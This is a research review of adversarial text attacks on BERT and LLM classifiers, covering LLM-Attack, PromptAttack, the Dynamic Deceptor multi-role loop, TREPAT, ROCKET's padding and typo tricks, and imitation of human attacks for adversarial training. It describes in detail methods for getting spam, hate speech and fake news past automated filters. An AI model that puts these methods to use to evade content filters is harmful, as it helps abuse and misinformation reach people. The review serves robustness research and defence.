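Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, began with the faults they saw in BAE, the attack that takes its replacements from BERT. In IMDB reviews, BAE changed "this silly film" to "this wonderful film", which reverses the opinion. It also changed the film title "Stupid Teenagers Must Die" to "Stupid Teenagers I Died", and "I love sci-fi" to "Me enjoys sci-fi".

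LLM-Attack ranks words by importance, much as BERT-Attack does. For each important word, it gives the LLM the current sentence and prompts it for 15 synonyms that would preserve the sentence's meaning and grammar, listed from the closest. LLM-Attack then tries these synonyms on the target classifier. The prompt doesn't include the label or the classifier's output, so it doesn't push the LLM towards words that weaken the opinion, but the search can still pick such words from the list.

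The attack must also change no more than 40% of the words, and each replacement must have the same part of speech as the original word and a nearby word vector. The changed text must score at least 0.9 for similarity to the original on a sentence encoder. The attack never changes pronouns, and it skips any name that a separate program recognises, so a rule protects names rather than the LLM's knowledge.

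Wang and colleagues' method, LLM-Attack, used ChatGLM-Pro, a Chinese LLM from 2023, to attack BERT classifiers on 500 test texts from each of three datasets. For comparison, they ran TextFooler and BAE twice, first with the original settings of each and then with LLM-Attack's constraints. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | Rotten Tomatoes | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original settings | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
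| TextFooler, LLM-Attack's constraints | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, original settings | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| BAE, LLM-Attack's constraints | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

Under equal constraints, LLM-Attack did better than BAE and worse than TextFooler on every dataset. The limit on vector distance may partly explain this. TextFooler picks its replacements by vector distance, so most of them fall within the limit, while the LLM may suggest a word that suits the sentence well but whose vector is too far from the original word's.

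LLM-Attack's advantage appeared when people read the results. Two evaluators judged successful examples from all three attacks, each run with the same constraints.

| Text | Evaluators gave the original label | Evaluators suspected alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reviews | 90.2% | not given |
| LLM-Attack | 89.1% | 13.0% |
| TextFooler | 78.3% | 56.5% |
| BAE | 77.2% | 39.1% |

By this measure, LLM-Attack's examples kept their labels almost as well as untouched reviews did. When the evaluators compared the attacks' versions directly, they picked LLM-Attack's more than half the time as the hardest to detect, the most grammatical and the easiest to understand, and GPT-4's choices were similar.

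These results are strong, but the test was small. Two people can't represent readers in general, and the percentages in the table all fit 92 judgements per attack, which would mean that both evaluators read the same 46 texts. If so, LLM-Attack and TextFooler differ by ten judgements on labels and forty on suspicion. The difference in suspicion is too large to be chance, but the difference in labels is less certain. The evaluators also saw only successful attacks, so we can infer little about the many texts that LLM-Attack failed to turn into adversarial examples.

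One of the study's examples also raises doubts about the judgements. The seed text promises patient viewers that "you'll be rewarded with some fine acting", and LLM-Attack changed "rewarded" to "advantaged". Both evaluators preferred this to TextFooler's "recompense with some wondrous acting" and BAE's "rewarded with some bad acting". LLM-Attack's version is the best of the three, but few native speakers would write "advantaged with some fine acting".

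### What the LLM adds and what the constraints add

The constraints alone cut TextFooler's success rate on Rotten Tomatoes by 58 points. Comparing LLM-Attack with the original TextFooler would therefore attribute much of the constraints' effect to the LLM.

The evaluators' judgements avoid this problem because all three attacks had the same constraints. The attacks differed mainly in the source of the replacement words. The comparison with BAE is the most informative, since both attacks choose words to suit the sentence. Using an LLM in place of BERT raised the success rate by 9 to 21 points, raised agreement with the original label from 77.2% to 89.1%, and cut suspicion by two thirds.

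But Wang and colleagues didn't report results for LLM-Attack without its constraints, so we can't tell how often the LLM alone would have spoiled a title or a pronoun. Their results therefore don't test the claim that an LLM handles names better.

A developer collecting training data also needs to know how many usable examples each attack produces. Averaged over the three datasets, constrained TextFooler fooled the classifier on 58% of the texts the classifier had originally got right, and LLM-Attack on 41%. If the evaluators' figures held for all the successful attacks, TextFooler would yield about 45 correctly labelled adversarial examples per 100 texts and LLM-Attack about 36. If the developer wanted only examples that readers don't suspect, LLM-Attack would yield about 35 and TextFooler about 25. The better method therefore depends on whether naturalness helps training. Wang and colleagues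 did not retrain any classifiers and left adversarial training to future work.

LLMs have supplied synonyms for other attacks too. *RAFT* (2024) describes an attack on classifiers that detect machine-written text. The attack marks a word in its context and prompts GPT-3.5 for replacements, discards those with the wrong part of speech, and keeps the one that most lowers the detector's score. The prompt replaces two steps of older attacks, which looked up similar words and then used another model to check whether they fitted.

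### PromptAttack: asking for a whole new sentence

Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, gave the LLM much more to do. Their target classifiers were LLMs that sort texts by following a prompt, without special training for the task. In PromptAttack, the same LLM also writes the adversarial examples. The attack prompt has three parts:

- **The original input** gives the text and its correct label.
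- **The objective** asks for a new version that keeps the meaning but should be classified under a different label.
- **The guidance** gives one of nine instructions for making the change, and tells the LLM to output only the new sentence.

The table abbreviates each instruction and gives its success rate against GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The rates are averages over six test sets covering film reviews, pairs of questions and several kinds of inference. For the last column, the prompt also included five worked examples of the change.

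| Level | Instruction | Success rate | With five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Put typos in at most two words | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Character | Change at most two letters | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| Character | Add at most two stray characters at the end | 8.9% | 10.4% |
| Word | Replace at most two words with synonyms | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Word | Delete at most two words that add no meaning | 5.3% | 8.4% |
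| Word | Add at most two neutral words | 9.7% | 13.4% |
| Sentence | Add a meaningless handle, such as @fasuv3 | 13.7% | 15.2% |
| Sentence | Paraphrase the sentence | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| Sentence | Change the sentence structure | 11.8% | 17.0% |

More natural changes weren't consistently more damaging. Adding a meaningless handle to the end of a sentence did about as much damage as fully paraphrasing it, and changing two letters did about as much as restructuring the sentence.

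Synonyms were the weakest option, at 3.2%. LLM-Attack also relies on synonyms but succeeded far more often, though against different classifiers. One likely reason is that LLM-Attack tests many candidates on the classifier and builds on the best ones, while a PromptAttack request makes only one attempt. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) adapts PromptAttack's synonym instruction for a comparison of attacks, repeating the request until the classifier gives a wrong answer or the limit of twenty tries is reached.

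PromptAttack gains most of its strength from combining the instructions. The full attack generates nine versions of each text and, among those that fool the classifier, keeps the one closest to the original by an automatic similarity score. With worked examples, it succeeded on 48.3% of GPT-3.5's correct answers, and on 75.2% of those for film reviews. Without them, it reached 42.5% against GPT-3.5, 50.8% against Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 63.2% against the 13-billion-parameter version. The worked examples made the attack weaker on the smaller Llama model, which tended to copy the arrow separating each example's original from its changed version.

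Xu and colleagues compared these results with AdvGLUE, an existing collection of adversarial examples that fooled GPT-3.5 only 25.5% of the time. PromptAttack had a considerable advantage in this comparison because it made new examples for each target model and had nine tries per text, while AdvGLUE's examples were made by attacking BERT and similar models.

The examples also transferred to other classifiers. Those made with GPT-3.5 fooled ordinary BERT classifiers 36.9% of the time on average, and 78.4% of the time on film reviews. They fooled BERT classifiers adversarially trained with FreeLB, a method that shifts word vectors instead of changing words, 34.7% of the time on average. The drop of about two points suggests that this kind of training offers little protection against LLM rewrites, though Xu and colleagues take it as evidence that adversarial training works. They didn't train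 any classifier on PromptAttack's output.

The objective in the prompt creates a problem because the LLM has to keep the meaning and also write something that should have a different label. Often the easiest way to change the label is to change some of the meaning. PromptAttack filters its output to catch this, but some doubtful cases pass. One review called a film "a triple-espresso endurance challenge", and the rewrite called it "an exhilarating triple-espresso endurance challenge". Another joked that robbery might be the director's only way to pay for a next project. In the rewrite, a ski mask "may provide the necessary means to finance his next project", and most of the insult is gone. GPT-3.5 rated both rewrites as positive, and a human reader might hesitate over the first.

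### LLMs that adapt to the classifier

Sultana and colleagues argue that fixed instructions such as PromptAttack's no longer work on better models. Their answer is to find out why a classifier gives its answer and to design the rewrite around that reason. They use one LLM with different prompts to fill several roles. The stronger of their two attacks, Dynamic Deceptor, works as follows:

1. The target classifier labels the seed text. The attack goes ahead only if the label is correct.
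2. A reasoning role explains what in the text probably led to that label, such as the phrase "free offer" in a spam message.
3. A planning role turns the explanation into an instruction written for this one text.
4. An attacking role follows the instruction and rewrites the text.
5. A checking role scores the rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10, and the target classifier labels the rewrite.
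6. If the classifier is still right or the similarity score is too low, the planning role receives a new explanation and the score, and revises its instruction. The attack gives up after eight rounds.

The attack needs only the classifier's predicted labels, not its probabilities. Static Deceptor, a version that needs less compute, drops the reasoning and planning roles. After each failure, the attacking role gets a standard message and has to choose the changes itself.

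The researchers tested both attacks on GPT-4o and on Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, using each model as both attacker and classifier. They used 100 texts per dataset, except for the general spam collection, where they used 300. They attacked only harmful texts, trying to get them classified as harmless. The fake-news texts were political claims that fact-checkers had given their worst rating. The table also includes their rerun of PromptAttack with all nine instructions and worked examples, but without its filter.

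| Target and dataset | Dynamic Deceptor | Static Deceptor | PromptAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text-message spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o, general spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, fake news | 65.5% | 63.1% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3, text-message spam | 63.5% | 74.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3, general spam | 61.3% | 75.4% | 0% |
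| Llama 3, hate speech | 98.9% | 89.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3, toxic comments | 86.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3, fake news | 100% | 100% | 0% |

PromptAttack's success rate fell from 48% on GPT-3.5 to about 1% or less on newer models, which suggests that newer models resist small unguided changes much better. But the tasks also changed. Xu and colleagues used ordinary film reviews and inference questions, while Sultana and colleagues deliberately chose blatant cases that their classifiers labelled very accurately. A typo is less likely to disguise an extremely abusive comment than to change how a classifier labels a lukewarm review.

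The new attacks' success rates are harder to interpret, because many of the rewrites may no longer fit their original labels. In one hate-speech example, a tweet insulted a woman and rated her out of ten. The planning role generated an instruction to make the tweet "respectful and non-objectifying", and the attacking role replaced the insult with "this person". In a fake-news example, the original claimed that a US congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company. The rewrite changed "responsible for" to "supported", which is a different claim and would need its own fact-check.

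Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting had what they call "neutralizing effects". Hateful texts became less aggressive, spam often lost its links and phone numbers, and some fake-news rewrites gained invented scenarios while still receiving high similarity scores. They point out that a spammer could put the links back by hand, but a developer who automatically added these rewrites to a training set would be labelling polite messages as hate speech. The study didn't ask people to label the rewrites, so the share of valid examples is unknown.

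The checking role was meant to prevent such changes. The researchers preferred an LLM to ordinary similarity measures because those can give high scores to sentences with opposite meanings. One popular measure gave 0.96 out of 1 to a pair of sentences calling a project "a complete success" and "a complete failure", while GPT-4o gave the pair 1 out of 10. Llama 3 was a worse judge than GPT-4o and gave high scores to some Static Deceptor rewrites that kept only fragments of the original message. This may explain why the simpler attack did better on Llama 3's spam tests.

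In further tests, attacks written by GPT-4o succeeded against Llama 3 at rates between 47.8% and 93.1%. Dynamic Deceptor's successful examples also fooled models that had not been used to make them, at rates from 68.5% to 100%. High transfer usually indicates a strong attack, but the transfer rate will also be high if the rewrites remove the hateful content from the tweets, because any accurate classifier will then label them harmless.

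Dynamic Deceptor cost about 7 cents per text on GPT-4o, and Static Deceptor cost 1.5 cents. The researchers tried several defences, such as paraphrasing each message before classifying it, but did not try retraining the classifier.

### Tests with later models

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, combine free rewriting with a search. Their attack, TREPAT, prompts an LLM to rephrase part of a text and splits the result into separate edits. For example, an LLM changed "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" to "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease", which TREPAT treats as three edits. It tries the edits on the classifier one at a time and combines the most damaging ones, so the final text can stay much closer to the original than the LLM's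 version.

The table shows results against BERT classifiers on four misinformation tasks, with at most 50 calls to the classifier per text. Each cell gives the share of texts on which the attack changed the classifier's answer, followed by the average automatically scored similarity between those altered texts and their originals.

| Texts and average length | BERT-Attack | LLM rewrites used whole | LLM rewrites split into edits |
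|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from news, some propaganda (24 words) | 34.6%, 0.72 | 56.3%, 0.54 | 38.7%, 0.71 |
| Claims with evidence (41 words) | 30.9%, 0.76 | 64.4%, 0.73 | 44.4%, 0.82 |
| Twitter threads, some with rumours (320 words) | 5.3%, 0.53 | 17.1%, 0.69 | 14.2%, 0.87 |
| News articles, some highly partisan (709 words) | 0% | 30.0%, 0.90 | 18.5%, 0.94 |

Whole rewrites changed more answers on every task, and splitting them preserved more of the meaning. The limit of 50 calls makes BERT-Attack look worse than it is, because BERT-Attack uses one call on every word before trying any replacement. With 250 calls, a different word-substitution search performed best. The limit is realistic for someone attacking a social network, but it wouldn't apply to a developer attacking their own company's classifier.

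Two linguists then compared TREPAT's successful examples with those of the best older attack on each task, usually a form of BERT-Attack, without knowing which was which. On meaning, they preferred TREPAT's version in 64% to 75% of the cases where they had a preference. On naturalness, TREPAT's share was only 59% for partisan news, 53% for propaganda, 52% for rumours and 40% for fact-checked claims. The linguists agreed with each other on naturalness only 63% of the time.

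So the advantage in meaning reappeared with a different LLM, but most of the advantage in naturalness didn't. TREPAT's method may partly explain this, since splicing edits into a sentence can produce phrases such as "their sincerely-held belief beliefs". The LLM's small size, 7 billion parameters, may also have contributed, although six LLMs with 1 to 9 billion parameters had scored similarly in an earlier round. Przybyła and colleagues also found that LLMs often replaced crude language with euphemisms, which resembles the softened hate speech in the Deceptor tests.

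Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, attacked complete fact-checking systems, which search for evidence before they label a claim true or false. One copy of GPT-4o rewrote the claim, and another revised the first copy's instructions after each failure, for up to ten attempts. The attack succeeded on 20% to 40% of claims against three modern systems. TextFooler, CLARE and two other older attacks never succeeded on more than 3.9%.

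The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is lopsided. The older attacks need probabilities, which the fact-checking systems don't provide, so they had to search on a stand-in classifier. They also had only ten queries each, too few even to rank the words in most claims. Bethany and colleagues conclude that rewriting accounts for most of the gap, because GPT-4o still reached 15% to 36% without the second copy. But that version also had direct access to the real systems, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from rewriting and how much from access.

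The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, harder to read, and full of words such as "reportedly", "might" and "potentially". These words can change the correct label, because a statement that something reportedly happened can be true even if it didn't happen. The attack did require each rewrite to pass two similarity measures and a GPT-4o check on its central claim. Human annotators helped set the similarity thresholds using other pairs of texts, but nobody judged the attack's output.

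Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, had people check whether rewrites kept a story's meaning. They trained ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, to tell true personal stories from invented ones. Llama 3.3 and human volunteers each had up to ten attempts to reverse the classifier's answer without changing a story's meaning, and saw its confidence after every attempt. A separate group of 349 people rated how well each version matched a short summary of the original story. Llama's rewrites matched the summaries as well as the originals did. The volunteers' rewrites matched less well, and the researchers removed the 70 lowest-rated of them. This supports the claim that an LLM can rewrite a whole text and keep its meaning.

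However, Llama made 90.6% of invented stories pass as true but only 4.2% of true stories pass as invented, while the volunteers succeeded about 52% of the time in both directions. Whatever its instructions, Llama wrote more complex sentences and used more sensory detail relative to words about thinking, and the classifier tended to label this style as truthful.

Much of the effect didn't require an adversarial instruction. When Pfründer and colleagues asked Llama only to paraphrase, 35.4% of the invented stories passed as true after one attempt, compared with 53.8% when they asked it to make the story sound true. Training on plain paraphrases would therefore be the right comparison for adversarial training with LLM rewrites.

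Llama 3.3, released in 2024, was chosen because it was a more effective attacker than the newer Qwen 3 and Gemma 4. This suggests that attacks won't automatically improve with each new LLM, although the three models may also have differed in size.

Because the result is one-sided, if a developer trained only on the rewrites that fooled the classifier, nearly all of them would be invented stories in Llama's style. The classifier could learn to treat that style as a sign of lying, and then wrongly flag honest people who had used an LLM to polish their writing. Adding rewrites of true stories, whether or not they fool the classifier, would make the style less useful for predicting lying.

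## The case for imitating real attackers

Training on Llama's rewrites prepares a classifier for Llama's style. Spammers and people trying to get insults past a comment filter may write quite differently. A third view is that a training example is useful if it resembles what real attackers write. It can be polished or garbled, and it doesn't have to stay close to any seed text.

### What an attacker needs

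In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have misjudged what attackers want. They distinguish four uses of adversarial examples: revealing security problems, testing models on unfamiliar input, explaining a model's decisions, and supplying training data. Their argument concerns the first use. Someone attacking a filter wants to get a message past it and have readers understand the harmful part. Neither goal requires hiding the changes from readers.

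Their example is a crude post about a toaster. One attack, of a kind people really use, put a space in the middle of the swear word and added "peace peace peace" at the end. The post looks odd but anyone can still understand it. PWWS, the dictionary-based word-substitution attack, changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and "place" to "topographic", which hides the meaning from readers as well as from the filter.

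Chen and colleagues also complain that most published attacks rely on things an ordinary attacker doesn't have. The attacks use the classifier's scores, while someone posting on a social network learns only whether the post went through. Many need hundreds of tries per text, and some need word vectors or a language model. The real attacks the researchers collected from Chinese social media were much simpler. People replaced, dropped or inserted characters, or padded the message with irrelevant ones.

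The researchers therefore prioritize fooling the filter, keeping the harmful meaning, and needing few tries. Keeping edits small and writing good prose are secondary, and an attacker can give them up when they conflict with those goals.

### An attack built from common tricks

To simulate such an attacker, Chen and colleagues wrote a program called ROCKET. It first pads the text with harmless words or symbols, using "peace" for abusive posts, "Reuters" for fake news, and ">" for spam, because that symbol often appears in ordinary emails. It then picks words and damages them at random by inserting a space or a stray character, deleting a character, swapping two neighbours, or replacing one character with another. "Foolish" might become "foo lish" or "foo1ish". The program receives only the filter's decision and stops when the filter gives the wrong answer.

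The researchers also assembled Advbench, ten datasets covering five security tasks, and attacked a BERT classifier on each dataset. The table shows success rates on three of the datasets, with the average number of calls to the classifier in brackets. DeepWordBug is an older attack that makes typos, shown at the stronger of two settings. For the last column, three people rated each altered text from 0 (no harmful meaning left) to 2 (harmful meaning fully kept).

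| Attack | Abusive tweets | Computer-generated reviews | Spam emails | Meaning kept in abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% (78) | 18.2% (360) | 0.1% (682) | 0.87 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% (139) | 94.6% (401) | 1.4% (2,955) | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug | 85.4% (22) | 68.8% (75) | 0% (182) | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% (19) | 97.2% (37) | 6.5% (57) | 1.98 |

Other attacks sometimes fool the classifier more often than ROCKET does. DeepWordBug beat it on tweets, and on satirical news BERT-Attack succeeded 30.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% for ROCKET. ROCKET, however, needs few calls and leaves abuse recognisable as abuse. BERT-Attack fooled the classifier on more than half of the tweets, but judges found little abuse left in its altered posts, so many of the successful ones would be useless to an attacker and mislabelled if used as training data.

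It is less clear how closely ROCKET resembles real attackers. Chen and colleagues took its rules from user data, practitioners' experience, earlier papers and reports of competitions, but also from their own intuition. Their settings for abusive posts add 180 copies of "peace" to the end, which a simple check for repeated words would catch.

These padded posts also show a weakness in automatic fluency scores. Perplexity measures how hard it is for a language model to predict each word, and researchers often treat low perplexity as a sign of fluent text. ROCKET cut the perplexity of the tweets by 98%, but a grammar checker found 45 more errors in each. Chen and colleagues suspect that perplexity fell because the language model was trained on a lot of informal writing. A simpler explanation is that after a few repetitions of "peace", the next one is easy to predict.

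Chen and colleagues then tried a defence designed for word swaps, which replaces rare words with more common ones. On the tweets, it repaired 85% of TextFooler's successful examples but only 13% of ROCKET's and about 1% of DeepWordBug's. So a defence can do well against the attacks researchers usually study and still fail when an attacker misplaces a space.

They didn't retrain a classifier on ROCKET's output, and they don't extend their argument to training data, where they write that developers may want high-quality examples with small changes. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) takes almost the opposite position. It says that obvious errors make for a poor attack on a real system, because people and grammar checkers notice them, but are acceptable when the aim is to make a model more robust. Neither position comes with an experiment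 that compares clumsy and polished training examples.

### When the attacker has to convince someone

Some attackers do need good prose. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news get a better response when they read naturally. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an unnatural text has a negligible effect on people even if it gets past the classifier, since people are likely to distrust an awkwardly worded phishing email.

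Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, reply to Chen and colleagues with the example of fake reviews, which have to get past a filter and then persuade shoppers. They also point out that some errors are more suspicious than others. If "gaced" replaces "graced" in a film review, a reader may assume a typo, but "usa childish comedies" in place of "american teen comedies" is much harder to explain.

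The two sides have different attackers in mind. People who post abuse only need readers to understand it, so realistic training data for a hate-speech filter should include disguised spellings and padding. Scammers need readers to believe them, so realistic data for a phishing filter would include fluent, plausible emails, which an LLM can write more easily than a word-swapping program can.

Researchers haven't settled on one standard. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still requires that people not easily notice the change. *Q-FAKER* (2025) tests an attack on four of the Advbench tasks, but measures quality by similarity to the original, perplexity and new grammar errors. Chen and colleagues had made two of these measures secondary.

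### Rounds of human attacks

A more direct way to learn what attackers write is to have people attack a classifier and keep the results. Adversarial NLI (ANLI) is a natural language inference dataset made this way in three rounds. Crowd workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis that they hoped the classifier would label wrongly. For each later round, the dataset's creators trained a stronger classifier, partly on the earlier attacks. The first round targeted BERT-Large, and the later two targeted RoBERTa models. The training sets for the three rounds hold 16,946, 45,460 and 100,459 human attacks.

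Dynabench, a platform for collecting data in this way, has a similar dataset for hate speech. The dataset's first round contains ordinary posts. In the next three rounds, people wrote posts that fooled the current classifier, then edited them slightly so that the opposite label applied. Half of each test set came from writers who weren't in the training set, which makes it harder for a classifier to score well by learning individual writers' habits.

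A developer can use these rounds to test robustness in a different way, by training a classifier on one round and measuring its accuracy on later ones, where people rather than a program chose the changes. The rounds aren't entirely independent, since the writers worked with similar instructions and software.

Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, used this test to find out whether synthetic attacks can supplement a limited supply of human ones. They note that human attackers make larger edits than word-swapping programs and learn from one another's successes. They trained a text generator on the attacks from an early round, used it to produce many more in the same manner, and trained the classifier on these as well.

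The classifier was BERT-Large. To generate attacks, the researchers fine-tuned T5, an older model that turns one text into another, on human examples instead of prompting an LLM. They chose T5 because it was about as good at inference tasks as BERT-Large, scoring 91% on MNLI against 89%. Any improvement in the classifier was therefore unlikely to come from a much more capable model's knowledge of the task.

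### Two ways to imitate an attack

Direct Imitation (DI) gives the generator a premise and the correct label, and trains it to produce the hypothesis that the crowd worker wrote. If $p$ is the premise, $y$ the label and $h_1,\dots,h_K$ the words of the human attack, training minimises

$$L_{\text{DI}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(h_k \mid h_1,\dots,h_{k-1},p,y)$$

The loss is small when the generator gives high probability to each word the human chose. After training, the generator writes up to 100 new hypotheses for each premise. Each hypothesis goes into the classifier's training set with its target label, even if it doesn't fit that label.

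Imitation plus Controlled Exploration (ICE) tries to reduce the number of wrong labels by steering the generator as it writes:

1. T5 learns two tasks from the human attacks: writing the hypothesis that goes with a premise, and predicting the label of a finished pair.
2. The researchers freeze T5 and train a small classifier, with a single layer, to predict the label from T5's internal values.
3. T5 begins a new hypothesis. Before each new word or part of a word, the small classifier judges the text so far, and the program adjusts T5's parameters ten times to make the intended label more likely.
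4. When the hypothesis is finished, the program restores T5's saved parameters and starts on the next example.

The adjustments in step 3 reduce this loss:

$$L_{\text{ICE}} = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{copy}}$$

$L_{\text{label}}$ is small when the small classifier predicts the intended label, and $L_{\text{copy}}$ is small when the new text matches the human attack. For ANLI the researchers set $\lambda$ to 0, so only the label mattered. For hate speech they set it to −1.5, which rewards text that differs from the original. A full run of ICE, including the training in the first two steps, took about 100 hours of GPU time.

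ICE mostly recombines phrases from the attacks it has seen. For example, it produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016" from two human-written hypotheses, one that the population of Nassau County had increased from 2010 to 2016 and another that the Crystal Mountain Resort was a tourist destination.

### How the retrained classifiers did

Each classifier in the table below had already trained on human attacks, from round 1 for ANLI and round 2 for hate speech. The rows differ in the synthetic examples added to that training. The figures are accuracy for ANLI and AUC for hate speech. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random hateful post as more hateful than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

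| Synthetic examples | ANLI 1 | ANLI 2 | ANLI 3 | Hate 2 | Hate 3 | Hate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| ICE, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% | – | – | – |
| DI, trained on human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
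| ICE, trained on human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

On ANLI, imitating human attacks raised accuracy on the two later rounds by 7 to 11 points. Word-swap examples lowered accuracy on round 2 and raised it by at most 2 points on round 3. When ICE imitated ordinary inference examples (fourth row), accuracy on the later rounds was 6 to 10 points lower than when it imitated attacks, so much of the benefit came from the human attacks and not from the generator alone.

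Still, the resulting classifiers are poor. ANLI has three labels, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Without synthetic examples, the classifier did slightly worse than that on rounds 2 and 3. With ICE, it did about 10 points better than guessing on round 2 and 7 points better on round 3.

Sinha and colleagues also trained a classifier on the real attacks from both round 1 and round 2. It got 38.4% of round 3 right, slightly less than the classifiers trained on round 1 plus imitations of it. By this more favourable measure, the imitations improved accuracy as much as 45,000 further human attacks did. Adding ICE examples based on both rounds raised accuracy on round 3 to 42.8%, a smaller gain than before.

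The hate-speech results are much weaker. Both imitation methods helped on round 2, the round they had imitated. On later rounds DI didn't help, and ICE's gains of 0.02 are about the size of the variation between runs. Wrong labels may partly explain DI's results. It learned from pairs of posts with opposite labels and often wrote posts that fit the opposite label better, such as a racist statement labeled "not hateful".

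This matters because hate speech is the more realistic of the two tasks. Chen and colleagues list natural language inference among the tasks that tell us little about security, since nobody has a reason to get a false entailment past a filter. The writers in both datasets also wrote their examples for a data-collection exercise, so the examples show how people attack a classifier when asked, which may differ from how spammers or abusers do it.

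The imitation methods also reduce accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples. The classifier's accuracy on these was 86% before it was trained on any attacks and 77% after training on the human ones. Adding DI examples reduced it to 69%, and adding ICE examples to 66%.

After training on TextFooler's examples, the classifier's accuracy on MNLI was 7%. A classifier can score that far below chance only if it consistently picks wrong answers, which suggests that something went wrong with the labels or the training. When other researchers retrained BERT on word substitutions from BERT-Attack or A2T, it lost less than a point of accuracy on ordinary inference examples. Sinha and colleagues mention the loss of ordinary accuracy as a general risk but don't explain the 7% figure. Without an explanation, their TextFooler result is weak evidence against word substitution in general. Their BERT-Attack result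 doesn't have this known problem, but they don't report ordinary accuracy for that classifier.

### The usual signs of quality

Three criteria that researchers commonly use to choose an attack did not reliably predict which training data would be more useful. These are whether the attack's examples keep their labels, how often they fool the classifier, and how closely they resemble the attacks the researchers expect to face.

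| Examples | Correct labels | Attack success | ANLI round 2 accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | 27.9% |
| DI | 39% | 87% | 39.1% |
| ICE | 78% | 88% | 43.4% |

The attack success rates are for the classifier trained on round 1 and include only examples with correct labels. TextFooler had more correct labels than DI and the highest success rate, but its examples were the least useful. Sinha and colleagues measured resemblance with MAUVE, a score that compares the overall make-up of two collections of text. TextFooler's examples were closer to the round 2 attacks than DI's, probably because TextFooler changes only a few words of a human attack.

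This shows that a dataset with a better score on one of these measures isn't always better for training. The measures may still matter, since ICE had by far the most correct labels and did best on round 2. Sinha and colleagues found no statistically significant correlations between the measures and the classifiers' accuracy, but they had very few datasets to compare. Even the nearly perfect correlation of −0.98 between attack success and accuracy on round 1 wasn't significant.

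The label figures are uncertain too. The researchers themselves judged 100 examples from each method. With samples this small, the gap between 51% and 39% could be chance, but 78% is too far from either figure for chance to explain the difference. The researchers didn't penalise bad grammar if the statement fitted its label, but they treated a misspelled name as a different person or place. This counts against TextFooler, which often changes names.

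TextFooler's high success rate may not mean much either. Its seed texts were human attacks, and attacks from that round already fooled the original classifier 78% of the time before TextFooler swapped any words. The comparison also relies on the TextFooler classifier, whose 7% score is unexplained. If a training mistake caused that score, the most striking counterexample no longer holds.

None of the three measures captures naturalness, but the examples give some idea of it. Many of ICE's hypotheses are clumsy, such as "There are at least several teams in life", and some repeat the same sentence several times. Sinha and colleagues found DI's sentences more coherent, even when the labels were wrong. Yet ICE did better than DI on round 2 and about as well on round 3, which is a reason to doubt that training examples have to read well, although the two methods also differed greatly in how many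 of their labels were correct.

### How many human attacks it takes

Sinha and colleagues also varied the number of human attacks that DI's generator learned from.

| Human attacks shown to the generator | ANLI 1 | ANLI 2 | ANLI 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic examples | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| 100 | 33.0% | 27.8% | 28.9% |
| 500 | 37.1% | 30.8% | 32.6% |
| 1,024 | 42.7% | 36.5% | 36.1% |
| 8,192 | 44.5% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

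When the generator was given 100 human attacks, its synthetic examples hurt the classifier. With about 1,000, they helped on later rounds, though accuracy on round 1 was still slightly lower than without them. A developer who has only 1,000 human attacks might not get the same result, because the researchers limited the generator's data but had already trained the classifier on all 16,946 attacks.

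Another limitation of every ANLI and hate-speech result is that nobody attacked the retrained classifiers. The later rounds were fixed collections of examples that people had written to fool other models, so they can't replace a fresh attack. Sinha and colleagues leave such an attack to future work.

### Showing real attacks to an LLM

T5 needed many human attacks because it had to learn the whole task from them. A modern LLM already writes fluently and can follow a pattern from a few dozen examples in its prompt, so the poor result with 100 attacks doesn't rule out success with an LLM. Sinha and colleagues suggest that other techniques for learning from few examples might do better.

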